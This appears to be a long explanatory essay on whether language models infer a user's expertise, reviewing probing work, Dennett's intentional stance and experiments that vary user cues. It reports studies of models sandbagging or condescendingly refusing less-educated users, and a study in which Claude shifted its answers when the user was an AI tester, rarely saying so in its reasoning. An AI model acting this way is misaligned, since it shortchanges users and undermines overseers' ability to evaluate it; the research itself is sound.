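Researchers might find a state that is high for the administrator's usual questions and low for the shop owner's, and find that raising it makes replies shorter and removes their definitions. They might label it "expert user", but the same results would fit "technical text" or "expects a short answer". The state could also be a decision to write a technical reply, which the model reached in some other way, rather than a description of the prompt.

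Herrmann and Levinstein ran into this problem in earlier work on truth. Other researchers had trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and the probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts that contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Negated sentences are easy to add to a dataset, but separating "true" from "true and easy to verify online" would be much harder.

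The same can happen with user traits. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* found that benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a conversational style lay along almost the same direction in the activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means the same direction). The paper's interpretation is that the model sorts users for safety along this axis. That may be right, but a representation of "friendly text" could presumably look much the same.

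One remedy Harding mentions is to test on inputs that have one of the correlated properties without the other. An owner who pastes in an error message has entered technical text without being an expert. An administrator who asks for a full explanation to keep on file is an expert who doesn't want a short answer. Harding thinks that if no inputs separate two properties, there may be no fact of the matter about which one the state represents.

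Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a state that represents truth. Two of them, accuracy and use, correspond to Harding's criteria of information and use. The other two, coherence and uniformity, would help to narrow down a state's content. Coherence requires, among other things, that the state respond to a sentence's meaning and not its phrasing. "I've run databases for ten years" and "databases have been my job for a decade" should therefore change an estimate of expertise by about the same amount. A large difference would suggest that the state depends on the wording.

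Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects. For example, a probe trained on questions about databases should also pick out the tax lawyers among people asking about tax. The same user can still get different scores for the two subjects, since few people are expert in both. If a model instead had a separate, unrelated state for every subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that it tracks expertise in some sense, but not that it has a single representation of it. There is weak evidence against uniformity even for truth, because other researchers found that positive and negative statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions.

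In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, rather than representing the world directly. This is a reason to prefer "technical text". However, his claim is about what the model as a whole represents. A model of text may still contain a part that tracks who wrote it, as Andreas's small network did for the type of author. Harding mostly avoids the question of whether models can represent anything beyond language. She defines representation relative to a task that the researcher specifies, which is another reason to say whether the task is predicting text or helping the user.

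### The intentional stance

We can also attribute beliefs to a system without looking inside it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. We can use physics, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can rely on the thing's design, and predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. Or we can take the intentional stance: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

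To apply this strategy to the shop owner's chatbot, we assume that it wants to help and believes he is a beginner. We can then predict that it will define its terms, warn him to make a backup and avoid unexplained commands. On Dennett's view, if such predictions keep coming true, the chatbot believes he is a beginner. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts much the same definition of belief for language models.

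A common objection is that this view attributes beliefs to so many things that learning a chatbot has them tells us little. Dennett himself says that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough, and he applies the strategy to clams, apple trees and even lightning.

Dennett defends the strategy by arguing that it has to work, and that it works only where there is a real pattern. People also use astrology to predict behaviour, but nobody is an "astrological system", because the predictions fail. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he says that talk of beliefs and desires captures patterns in human affairs that impose themselves "with great vigor" despite endless physical variation.

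*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter rule, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so it is useful to say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat's behaviour already has one simple mechanical explanation, so saying that it has beliefs adds nothing. If researchers found one internal state behind all the ways in which a chatbot's replies fit the user, they would have a single mechanism that covers those cases. This would confirm the inference account but, under the unity condition, make it less necessary to talk about belief.

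Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in the processing behind their behaviour, and that this difference can determine whether the behaviour is intelligent. He imagines a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

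But the choice between the inference and correlation accounts doesn't depend on who is right about intelligence. The two models in the database example reply identically, though one estimates the asker's expertise and the other uses a stored number. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict both equally well and attribute the same belief to both, yet the inference account is true only of the model that estimates expertise. Dennett may be right about what a belief is, but his test can't replace evidence about how a model gets from the prompt to the reply.

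The stance is also harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. When the shop owner writes "I'm new to this", a simple reply may reflect the model's estimate of what he knows, or the model may have taken the sentence as a request for simple writing.

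Even so, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concluded that attributing beliefs to models can be a useful abstraction. It tested whether models' outputs fit a single underlying belief state that could be used to predict them. The tests used one-off decision problems, not conversations, and the paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models have beliefs.

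### Three meanings of "sense"

When people ask whether a chatbot can "sense" that they are experts, they may be asking about detection, judgement or felt awareness.

A smoke alarm detects smoke without having beliefs about it. A chatbot would detect expertise in the same way if some internal state carried information about the user's expertise and the model used that state in replying. The state could represent "technical text" and still detect expertise reasonably well, just as a smoke alarm helps to detect fires although it responds only to smoke.

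To judge a user's expertise, a model must also have a state that is about what the user knows. A specialist who writes plainly can make that state wrong, and her next message can correct it. The state doesn't have to be a conscious thought. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, and say that people usually identify beliefs by their role in producing intentional action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believing something needn't involve actively reflecting on it. For example, a pharmacist can take a customer for a nurse and talk to her accordingly without putting the thought into words.

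Evidence for an internal estimate therefore bears on judgement, but it may not be enough to establish it. Harding's criteria apply only to parts of a system, and a part of a model could represent the administrator as an expert without the model as a whole regarding her as one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words refer to things because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. According to the paper, even if Grindrod is right, the model may not perform the mapping intentionally, so the argument can't justify attributing mental properties to it. Herrmann and Levinstein set a more practical standard. The better a state meets their four requirements, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief, though they accept that models may have no such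 states.

*AI and World Models* (2026) denies that a language model contains any beliefs, and warns that people instinctively infer mental states in anything that converses with them. The warning is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot has worked out how much you know, but it doesn't apply to experiments that measure or change activations.

Felt awareness of a user's expertise would mean that the model consciously experiences noticing that it is talking to an expert. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that models feel anything, and says that the emotional tone of a message only changes the probabilities of possible outputs. Even if that is right, a model could still have an internal estimate of the user's expertise, because the estimate would also work by changing those probabilities.

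## Experiments that change the cues and compare the replies

Much of the evidence on how chatbots adapt to their users comes from experiments that compare replies without examining the model's internals. The experimenter asks the same question twice, changing only a cue about who is asking. For the question about the slow database, she could begin one prompt with "I've run databases for ten years" and the other with "I run a small shop". She could count the words and technical terms in each reply, check whether the advice is right, and note any refusals.

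Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random and can answer the same prompt in different ways, so the experimenter needs many replies to each prompt. She also needs replies to the question without any cue. Otherwise, a gap between the two users could mean either that the administrator got a better answer than usual or that the shop owner got a worse one. The hardest part is finding a cue that signals expertise without changing what the user is asking. "I run a small shop" also suggests that the database is small, which could change the right advice.

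A user would first notice a reply's length and vocabulary, but these are also the features a model is most likely to copy from the prompt's style. Accuracy looks like a better test, since a chatty prompt contains no wrong answers to copy. Accuracy is also easy to score, and most of the experiments below use questions with a fixed set of answers.

### Biographies in front of exam questions

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, by Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, builds on 2022 work by Perez and colleagues. Perez's team studied "sandbagging", in which a model endorses misconceptions or gives wrong information when the user appears to be less educated. The team described users only as "very educated" or "very uneducated", used one set of questions, and did not report the models' accuracy when no description was given.

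Poole-Dayan and colleagues added that baseline, a second set of questions and two more traits (command of English and country of origin). They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from the first half of 2024. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. Each prompt was a short first-person biography followed by a multiple-choice question.

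GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies. "Jimmy", from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and repairs old cars. "Alexei", from a Russian village, has the same hobby and writes in broken English. "Dr. Sharon Williams" is a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users than with no biography, and accuracy dropped most for the user who was both less educated and a non-native speaker. On SciQ, only Claude was clearly less accurate for both less educated users.

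These biographies differ in spelling, grammar and interests as well as education. To isolate the effect of education, the researchers wrote more pairs with very similar language and identical hobbies. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Questions | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
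|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 81.00 | 79.93 | 79.07 | 80.42 | 80.17 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 96.17 | 95.40 | 96.20 | 96.00 | 95.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | TruthfulQA | 78.17 | 76.50 | 74.05 | 77.36 | 66.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | SciQ | 95.60 | 94.10 | 91.70 | 94.80 | 69.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 44.11 | 48.47 | 45.65 | 48.35 | 50.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | SciQ | 88.70 | 67.44 | 74.27 | 76.98 | 66.03 |

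None of GPT-4's differences from the baseline was significant. In a separate test with less educated users from the US, Iran and China, its SciQ score fell, but only by two to three points.

Claude's scores changed much more. On SciQ, it did about equally well for highly educated American and Iranian users, but its score was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian. The effect of education therefore depended on the user's country. Some of the drop came from refusals, which count against accuracy. Averaged over both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography and 3.01% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions for every type of user.

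Llama 3's results are hard to explain by the user's education. Every biography in the table lowered its SciQ score, and the score was lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. In another experiment, which used biographies adapted from the real web pages of PhD students, Llama 3 scored 89% to 90% for highly educated Americans, compared with 67% in the table. The researchers found no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but this gap of more than 20 points suggests that something else in the text affects Llama 3's score more than the user's education does.

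Some of Claude's refusals referred to what the user could be expected to know. In one, Claude said the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". This is the closest the study comes to addressing expertise. Claude hardly needed to infer anything to make this apparent judgement of the user, because the biography had already described the village and the lack of schooling.

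The same refusals suggest another explanation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. One reply begins "Well shucks", complains about big scientific words, and says that the speaker's expertise is in car repair and whittling, which are Jimmy's hobbies. Claude seems to have continued the text as Jimmy instead of answering him, and a character who never studied biology will naturally fail a biology question. If this happened often, the lower accuracy shows that Claude could imitate the person in the biography, rather than that it fitted its answers to that person. Accuracy is then a less reliable measure than it seemed, because a model can copy a speaker's likely mistakes as well as his style.

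It is also unclear how far these results apply to expertise. Jimmy left school early, but his neighbours bring him their broken engines. A model that estimated his expertise subject by subject should treat him as a beginner in biology and an expert in carburettors. The study compared biographies across general sets of questions, so its results can't be used to distinguish such a model from one that responds to poor schooling in every subject.

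### Several cues for one kind of user

If a single estimate of a trait drives a model's replies, different cues to that trait should have similar effects. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested this for gender, race and age in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They signalled each trait in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt (the operator's instructions) or the user's message. The other two used an earlier conversation, either a real one or one written by a language model. Seven models then answered 1,666 questions, including whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and who was at fault in a quarrel, which produced over 10 million replies.

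The correlations between results under different cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, but much of this agreement presumably comes from the questions, because the correlations were calculated across questions as well as users. A model that tells people with chest pain to see a doctor and people with a paper cut that they don't need one will produce highly correlated results under any two cues, even if it ignores both, so the high correlations don't establish that the cues are interchangeable.

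The differences between groups of users varied far more. Across 24 combinations of task and trait, names in the system prompt produced significant differences between groups in one, real conversation histories in nine, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. Another cue produced exactly the same differences as real histories in only two of those nine combinations. On two tasks, conversation histories often led to higher scores for Black users and lower scores for White users, while explicit statements of race had the opposite effect.

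Weeber and colleagues conclude that the models do not appear to connect a user's history, or even the user's name, with internal representations of explicit labels such as "Black". They inferred this from the replies and didn't examine any activations. They also suggest that a model may take an explicit statement as a sign that the user wants a personalized answer. If so, "I am 60 years old" affects the reply partly because the model treats it as a request for personalization.

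In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts requesting medical, legal and salary advice. The prompts signalled the user's race or gender by name, dialect (for race only), earlier conversation or explicit label. To separate the effect of these cues from that of the question, they subtracted each model's answer to the same question without a cue. For race, the changes in the answers depended more on the type of cue than on the group it signalled. They correlated at about 0.98 when the same cue signalled two different racial groups, compared with about 0.66 when two different cues signalled the same group.

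Some of that must be an effect of format. Simply adding a line that says the user's name is Tyrone may change the answer, and a line with any other name has almost the same form. Comparing Black and White users under the same cue removes most of this effect. Even so, in eight of the nine model-task pairings, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

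A defender of the inference account can reply that some cues are stronger evidence of expertise than others. In the earlier slow-database example, an asker who gives no cue is an expert with probability 0.3, and 31% of such askers get a reply without definitions. The term "B-tree" raises these figures to 0.77 and 64%. If a weaker cue raised the probability only to 0.5, the share of replies without definitions would rise to 45%, about 43% of the effect that "B-tree" has.

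Now suppose that 40% of experts and 90% of novices get a warning to make a backup. With no cue, 75% of askers get the warning. "B-tree" lowers this to about 52% and the weaker cue lowers it to 65%, so the weaker cue again has about 43% of the effect of "B-tree". The percentages match because both cues affect the reply only by changing the estimated probability that the asker is an expert. The match depends on this formula. Even without the formula, two cues that raise the estimate should push a given feature of the reply in the same direction, as long as that feature only increases or only decreases with the estimate.

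Differences in strength can therefore explain why names had weaker effects than explicit statements, but they can't explain the reversals. To explain those, the defender must also argue that cues carry other information. A name also hints at social class. A conversation history introduces its own topics, which Weeber and colleagues did not control for. Dialect changes the wording of the question itself. Tonneau and colleagues found that the prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine model-task pairings.

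This second reply is plausible, but it includes much of the correlation account, because each cue can also affect the answer directly and not only through a shared estimate of the user's expertise. The model's answers alone don't show how much of the effect comes through that estimate.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to name the user's race, though this method has its own problems. In seven of the nine pairings, the race the model named predicted its advice and had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it named the user as Black rather than White, while the intended race made a difference of $238, which was not significant. This is what we would expect if an estimate of race affected the advice. But OLMo 2's answers differed more with dialect than any other model's, even though it never named a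 user as Black on the basis of African American dialect. In that case the dialect seems to have affected the answers directly, though the model may have used an estimate of race that it didn't report.

These results may not apply to expertise. In most of these tasks a user's race or gender shouldn't change the answer, and developers may well train models to ignore it. Adapting to what the user knows is often helpful, so training could produce a single estimate of expertise that draws on different cues, even in a model that has no such estimate for race. To test this, an experimenter could signal expertise with a stated job, a piece of jargon or an earlier question that only a specialist would ask, then check whether each cue changes the definitions, warnings and length of the replies in the same proportions.

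### Levels of expertise in real conversations

The study by Palta and colleagues is about expertise itself, but it did not change any cues. GPT-4-Turbo rated the level of expertise each user showed, the level the Copilot replies assumed, and how expert the replies were. It rated the replies "proficient" or "expert", the top two of five levels, in 77% of the conversations, but rated 63.9% of users as novices and only 6.8% as proficient or expert. The replies were more expert than the user in four out of five conversations.

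A reply can show expertise without being written for experts, as when a doctor explains a fracture to a child. An assistant that often gives expert replies may therefore not be treating every user as an expert. GPT-4-Turbo rated 42.4% of the replies as expert but judged that only 1.1% assumed an expert reader. The most common assumed level was intermediate, at 37.2%.

The published percentages also allow a rough check on whether the level of expertise assumed in the replies depended on the user's. If the two had been unrelated, the replies would have assumed too much knowledge in about 59% of conversations, too little in 16%, and the right amount in 26%. The actual figures were 57%, 4% and 38%. The replies therefore fitted users better than chance, mainly because they seldom assumed too little. For the many users who showed little knowledge, the replies assumed too much about as often as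 those of a system that ignored the user.

Even the better-than-chance fit may come from the subject or difficulty of the questions rather than from adaptation to the user. The labels may also be unreliable. Three of the researchers checked 150 conversations and agreed at least 70% of the time with the ratings, which were simplified to three levels because the researchers had found five very hard to tell apart. The instructions to GPT-4-Turbo also describe novices as people who may ask vague or general questions, so a database administrator who types a hurried message on her phone could easily be labeled a novice. A reply that suited her by assuming more knowledge would then count as a mistake.

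Users did not seem to mind replies pitched above their level. Palta and colleagues estimated satisfaction from the conversations and found that it fell when the reply was pitched below the user's level of expertise. The correlation was −0.29 for complex tasks and close to zero for simple ones. Training on people's ratings could therefore favour replies pitched at a high level for everyone, which would not require the model to estimate the user's expertise.

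### A background that nobody can set

Jin and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the inferred background itself, not just the effect of the wording. In the notation of causal inference, P(Y | do(B = b)) is the distribution of replies *Y* when someone sets the background *B* to the value *b*, regardless of what the prompt would have suggested. The background has a causal effect if two settings lead to different distributions:

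P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

For the football question, the ideal experiment would keep the spelling "colour" and switch the model's estimate of the user from British to American. The researchers could not do this, so they used what they call an indirect intervention. They chose two backgrounds, took many prompts in a style typical of the first, and rewrote each in the style of the second while preserving its meaning. They then collected the model's reply to each version and tested whether the paired replies differed.

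When the replies have numerical scores, the test uses the difference in score within each pair, averaged over all pairs. If background had no effect, each reply in a pair would be equally likely to score higher. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. If the flipped averages are rarely as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

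In an experiment on education, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 518 essay prompts from standard American English into African American English and into the English of a second-language learner. Seven models wrote essays in response, and an automatic scorer graded them. Because there were three styles to compare, a difference counted as an effect only if its p-value was 0.017 or less. Six of the seven models showed an effect by this standard, but the paper counts only Alpaca as showing one. Alpaca, an early open model from 2023, had the largest average differences, at up to 1.11 points.

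The method depends on rewriting a prompt without changing its meaning, which is hard to do. One Standard English prompt includes the instruction to "use specific reasons" to support the answer, while the African American English version has only "Why you say that?" A model could reasonably respond to the second version with an essay that gives fewer specific reasons, without having inferred anything about the user's schooling.

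Another experiment by Jin and colleagues relates more directly to the user's knowledge. The user first stated a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, and then asked a question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. False beliefs lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 7 points, from 88.7%, and Llama 2 70B's by more than 9. Of eight models, only GPT-3.5-Instruct showed no significant effect.

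Simple copying can't explain such a drop when the belief and the question are about different subjects, since the statement about the earth contains nothing about vaccines to copy. The models may have formed a general estimate of what the user believes or knows. They may instead have learned that false claims tend to appear together, and so inferred something about the text rather than its writer. Prompt length may also have had an effect, since the prompts with false beliefs averaged 26 words and those with true beliefs averaged 15.

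An indirect intervention overestimates the effect of background if the wording also affects the reply directly, as the correlation account allows. Jin and colleagues discuss how the estimate can also be too low, because the model may infer a different background from the one the rewriting was meant to suggest. Both errors can happen in the same experiment, so the result could be too high or too low.

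Suppose an experimenter rewrites the shop owner's question in the administrator's style, and the share of replies without definitions rises by 30 percentage points. If the meaning stayed the same, the increase shows how much the wording matters. But it could occur whether the model inferred the user's expertise or only reacted to the words. Testing more cues, especially contradictory ones, would narrow the possibilities. Unchanged replies wouldn't settle the question either because, as Jin and colleagues point out, a model may identify a user's background without using it.

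## Asking the model how expert the user is

A researcher can show a model someone's message and ask how expert the writer is, instead of comparing replies. To check the model's answers, she needs another measure of the writer's expertise, such as a quiz, a questionnaire or the writer's own rating. If the answers match that measure, the model can identify a user's level when asked. It is harder to establish whether the model also judges the user's level when it is just answering a question.

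### Queries from people who rated themselves

In *ExPerT*, forty university students used a chatbot for three 25-minute tasks, one each in chemistry, computer science and business. Before sending each query, they rated their familiarity with its topic on a five-level scale from Novice to Expert. They sent 1,270 queries, rating themselves novices on 651 and experts on only 45. The ratings were somewhat related to knowledge. On a nine-question quiz, people who called themselves novices in a subject averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, and those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7.

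GPT-4.1 then guessed the rating for each query. The table shows how many levels its guesses were from the users' own ratings, on average. The figure for always answering "Novice" follows from the number of queries at each level.

| Method | Average error in levels |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method tested | 1.162 |
| Always answering "Novice" | about 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 with typing rhythm only | 0.790 |
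| GPT-4.1 with the query's text only | 0.488 |
| GPT-4.1 with text and typing rhythm | 0.398 |

The paper's headline result, a 65.7% reduction in error, compares the full system with the best earlier method, which did worse than always answering "Novice". Adding typing rhythm to the text reduced the error by only about 18%, from 0.488 to 0.398.

An error of 0.488 means that GPT-4.1's guesses from the text were off by about half a level on average. If every wrong guess had missed by exactly one level, the average squared error would also have been 0.488. It was 0.858, so some guesses missed by two levels or more.

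Even this overstates how much a single query reveals, because GPT-4.1 also had ten of the same user's other queries, each with the user's own rating. If the user rated nine of them at novice level, "Novice" is a good guess for the next query regardless of its content. The full system made larger errors when the ten examples came from other people.

The gain from typing rhythm is also uncertain because the instructions differed. With both text and typing rhythm, GPT-4.1 had to start from the user's usual level and normally move no more than one level from it. With text only, it had to compare the query with the examples and choose a level. Some of the 18% gain may therefore come from better instructions.

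In one case, a self-described expert in computer science asked the chatbot to "tell me everything" about two methods of scheduling processes. From the text alone, GPT-4.1 predicted "Novice", with the explanation that a request for everything is typical of someone who wants a general overview. With typing rhythm added, it predicted "Expert", citing the user's fluent typing of the technical terms and a similar example rated expert. However, the required format put the level before the explanation, so GPT-4.1 generated its reasons after the level, and they may not describe how it reached its prediction.

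Technical terms can also make a novice look like an expert. Participants couldn't paste text into the chatbot, but they could type out terms such as "non-controlling interests" from their printed instructions. One user who did something like this pressed backspace 39 times while typing "accounting", and GPT-4.1 classified the query as a novice's. GPT-4.1 had been told that technical terms alone are weak evidence of expertise because a novice might copy them from class notes. A chatbot answering an ordinary question doesn't normally get this warning.

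### Users written by a language model

David, Meidan and colleagues (2025), in *ProfiLLM*, estimate a user's knowledge separately for 23 areas of IT and security, such as storage, encryption and web browsers. Each area starts with a score of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. For every message, GPT-4o picks the relevant areas and scores the knowledge the message shows. The system then combines this score with the previous one:

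new score = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous score

The weight α is 0.8/(1 + 0.1*i*) for the *i*th message about that area, so it is about 0.73 for the first message and smaller for each later one. For example, one real user scored 2.66 for managing files on a questionnaire. GPT-4o scored the first message at 2.75, which moved the estimate from 3 to about 2.8.

After one message, the gap between the estimated and true scores shrank by about 30% on average across areas. It shrank by 65% for novices and 55% for advanced users but grew by 75% for intermediate users. The initial score of 3 is already nearly right for intermediate users, so one inaccurate reading can easily make the estimate worse. David and colleagues also note that novices and advanced users tend to use more distinctive language. Longer messages did not produce significantly better estimates.

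These results come almost entirely from synthetic users. David and colleagues surveyed 63 people and grouped their answers into three typical profiles. They made 352 variations on these profiles, had GPT-4o turn each into a written character, and had the characters discuss computer faults with a chatbot, which produced 1,760 conversations. Another model, Claude, rated how well each character's behaviour and phrasing matched its profile and how natural the conversation was. The researchers then removed the lower-rated conversations, leaving 1,315 from 263 synthetic users.

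GPT-4o therefore both simulated the users and estimated their expertise, and Claude helped to remove users whose writing didn't match their profile. The simulated users had instructions to phrase their messages to suit their profile, and the prompt for creating low-skill users suggested craftspeople who work entirely by hand. The results show that GPT-4o can recognize a language model's idea of how novices and experts write, but they can't show how often real people write that way. A database administrator who writes hurried, plain messages might well have failed the profile check, although she is the kind of user a model is likely to misjudge.

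One of the paper's examples has a similar weakness. "How can I decrypt .locky files encrypted by ransomware?" gets the top score of 5, and "My PC wants money to free my locked files" gets a 2. But ".locky" is a file extension, so a victim with no knowledge of security could read it off the screen. David and colleagues found a similar pattern of errors with real people, but they tested only five, all graduate engineering students working on the same fault.

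### Asking the user instead

*Clarify User Expertise* argues that a single query often contains too little information and that the assistant should ask the user a question before answering. To show the problem, the paper gave GPT-4o questions from two exam sets, five times each, and asked it to place the asker at one of five expertise levels or answer "Unknown". Agreement between the five runs was 0.41 on one set and 0.31 on the other, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the second set, GPT-4o answered "Unknown" 82.8% of the time. That is a sensible answer for exam questions that no particular person has asked, though the paper treats it as an inability to judge expertise.

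In the main experiment, the experimenters took queries from exams and then assigned levels of expertise to the simulated users asking them. Models given only the query identified the right level 16% to 22% of the time, while random guessing would give 20%. The wording probably contained no cues to the user's level, so this result doesn't show that the models missed any.

When the assistant asked follow-up questions, an average of 1.2 per conversation, accuracy rose to between 77% and 87%. With human participants, accuracy was between 56% and 77%. These participants were also role-playing, each with an assigned level of expertise and a list of concepts that someone at that level should know. The experiment therefore shows that a model can infer someone's level from role-played answers, which is easier than judging people who misremember, bluff or have uneven knowledge.

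The earlier database example, in which 120 experts and 35 novices used the term "B-tree", shows why asking helps. Suppose the assistant asks when a B-tree index would not speed up a search, and 90% of the experts (108) and 20% of the novices (7) answer correctly. A correct answer then raises the probability that the user is an expert from 0.77 to 0.94, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.30. An owner who copied the term from an error message would probably answer incorrectly, while an administrator who writes plainly would probably answer correctly.

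A good question for gauging expertise gets different answers from experts and novices, and users are willing to answer it. *Clarify User Expertise* had its assistant practise on simulated users who could refuse to answer, and used the results to develop guidance on what to ask and how to ask it. Removing the guidance on how to ask lowered user satisfaction.

### Judging on request and judging while answering

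The models in these studies are told to estimate the user's level, but ordinary chatbots usually aren't. Most people can count the vowels in a sentence if asked, but they don't do it whenever they read. A model might likewise estimate expertise only when prompted to.

Asking a model about the user's expertise may lead it to make an inference it otherwise wouldn't. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so instructions placed before the user's query, as in *ExPerT*, can change how the model processes the query. Putting the question about expertise after the query would leave the query's activations unchanged, but the model could then infer the user's level while processing the question, which wouldn't be there in a normal conversation. In both cases, a correct answer shows that the model can extract information about expertise from the text, but not that it would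 have done so unasked.

A follow-up study in *ExPerT* compared replies written with and without a stated level of expertise. Sixteen of the original participants rated three replies to each of their earlier queries. A model wrote the first from the query alone, the second from the query and the user's own rating of their expertise, and the third from the query and *ExPerT*'s estimate of it. The average scores were 3.59, 4.01 and 3.98 out of 5. The differences were larger for queries from self-described experts, with averages of 3.52, 4.28 and 4.12.

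The higher ratings could come from new information about the user or from the instructions on how to write for people at each level. The model that had only the query lacked those instructions, as well as the typing data and the ten rated examples behind the estimate of the user's level. If that model had already adapted its reply fully to each user, adding the level should have made little difference. But the ratings don't show whether it had formed its own estimate and made too little use of it.

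In the Copilot conversations studied by Palta and colleagues, the replies often assumed more knowledge than the user had shown, according to GPT-4-Turbo's ratings. This gap doesn't necessarily show an unused ability to judge expertise, because GPT-4-Turbo rated all of the user's messages together, including ones that Copilot didn't yet have when it wrote its first reply.

*ExPerT* gives further reason to doubt the ratings. It tested a classifier inspired by this method on its own participants. The classifier's guesses clustered around "Intermediate", even though the participants rated themselves novices on half of the queries. Its average error was 1.307 levels, worse than always answering "Novice".

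A model may use an estimate of the user's expertise but fail to report it when asked, because the question has to specify a scale that the estimate might not fit. Training might also discourage the model from making personal guesses about users. A classifier that reads the model's activations might identify the user's level more accurately than the model's own answer does. Asking again after each new message would show whether the stated level changes sensibly, but that level could still differ from the estimate the model uses.

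### Recognized users and silent reasoning

In a study published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found evidence of this gap between what a model does and what it mentions. They examined what happens when a model recognizes a particular person, so the study is mainly about identity rather than skill.

The experiments used Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the user's email address in the text it gives the model. They presented 280 user identities through email addresses, folder names and short notes about the user. The identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organizations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6 received the same tasks for each user. These included rating its confidence that it would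 act as it had said in a moral dilemma, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, and grading other replies.

When someone using a famous person's identity asked Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about them, it named specific achievements for 61% to 71% of these people, which shows that it can often do this when asked.

The user's identity also affected Claude's answers on the other tasks, which had nothing to do with who the user was. When the user was a well-known AI figure rather than a member of the public, Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower on average. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a 10-point scale. These averages are small, but some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight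 standard deviations from the average for the general public.

Zhong and colleagues checked Claude's reasoning in 14,066 trials, mostly involving the people with the largest effects, and found that it mentioned the user in only 118 (0.84%). They had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, so the full text might have mentioned the user more often. But when they repeated part of the experiment with reasoning switched off, the average effect of well-known AI figures on confidence was still 80% to 83% as large. Evidently, who the user was could affect Claude's answer without Claude writing it out first.

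A smaller comparison covered 24 models from six families. When the user was identified as Askell, 22 of them stated lower confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning traces and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 63%, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably conclude that these Claude and GPT models were ignoring the user, although some of them changed their answers significantly.

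These effects don't prove that Claude has the kind of user model the inference account describes. A famous researcher's name may appear in training text alongside cautious statements about what AI systems can do, and that association could make a cautious answer more likely even if Claude doesn't estimate anything about the person. The tool also gave Claude the name and email address directly, whereas a user's expertise usually shows through clues in the conversation.

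Zhong and colleagues came closer to testing expertise in an additional experiment with 32 invented employees of AI companies. They changed only the sentence describing each person's job. When the job was testing AI models for misbehaviour, Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by an average of 3.82 points, more than the average drop for famous people. Claude was also much more explicit in its reasoning this time. For some of these users, it mentioned who they were in 25% of responses and the possibility of a test in 48%.

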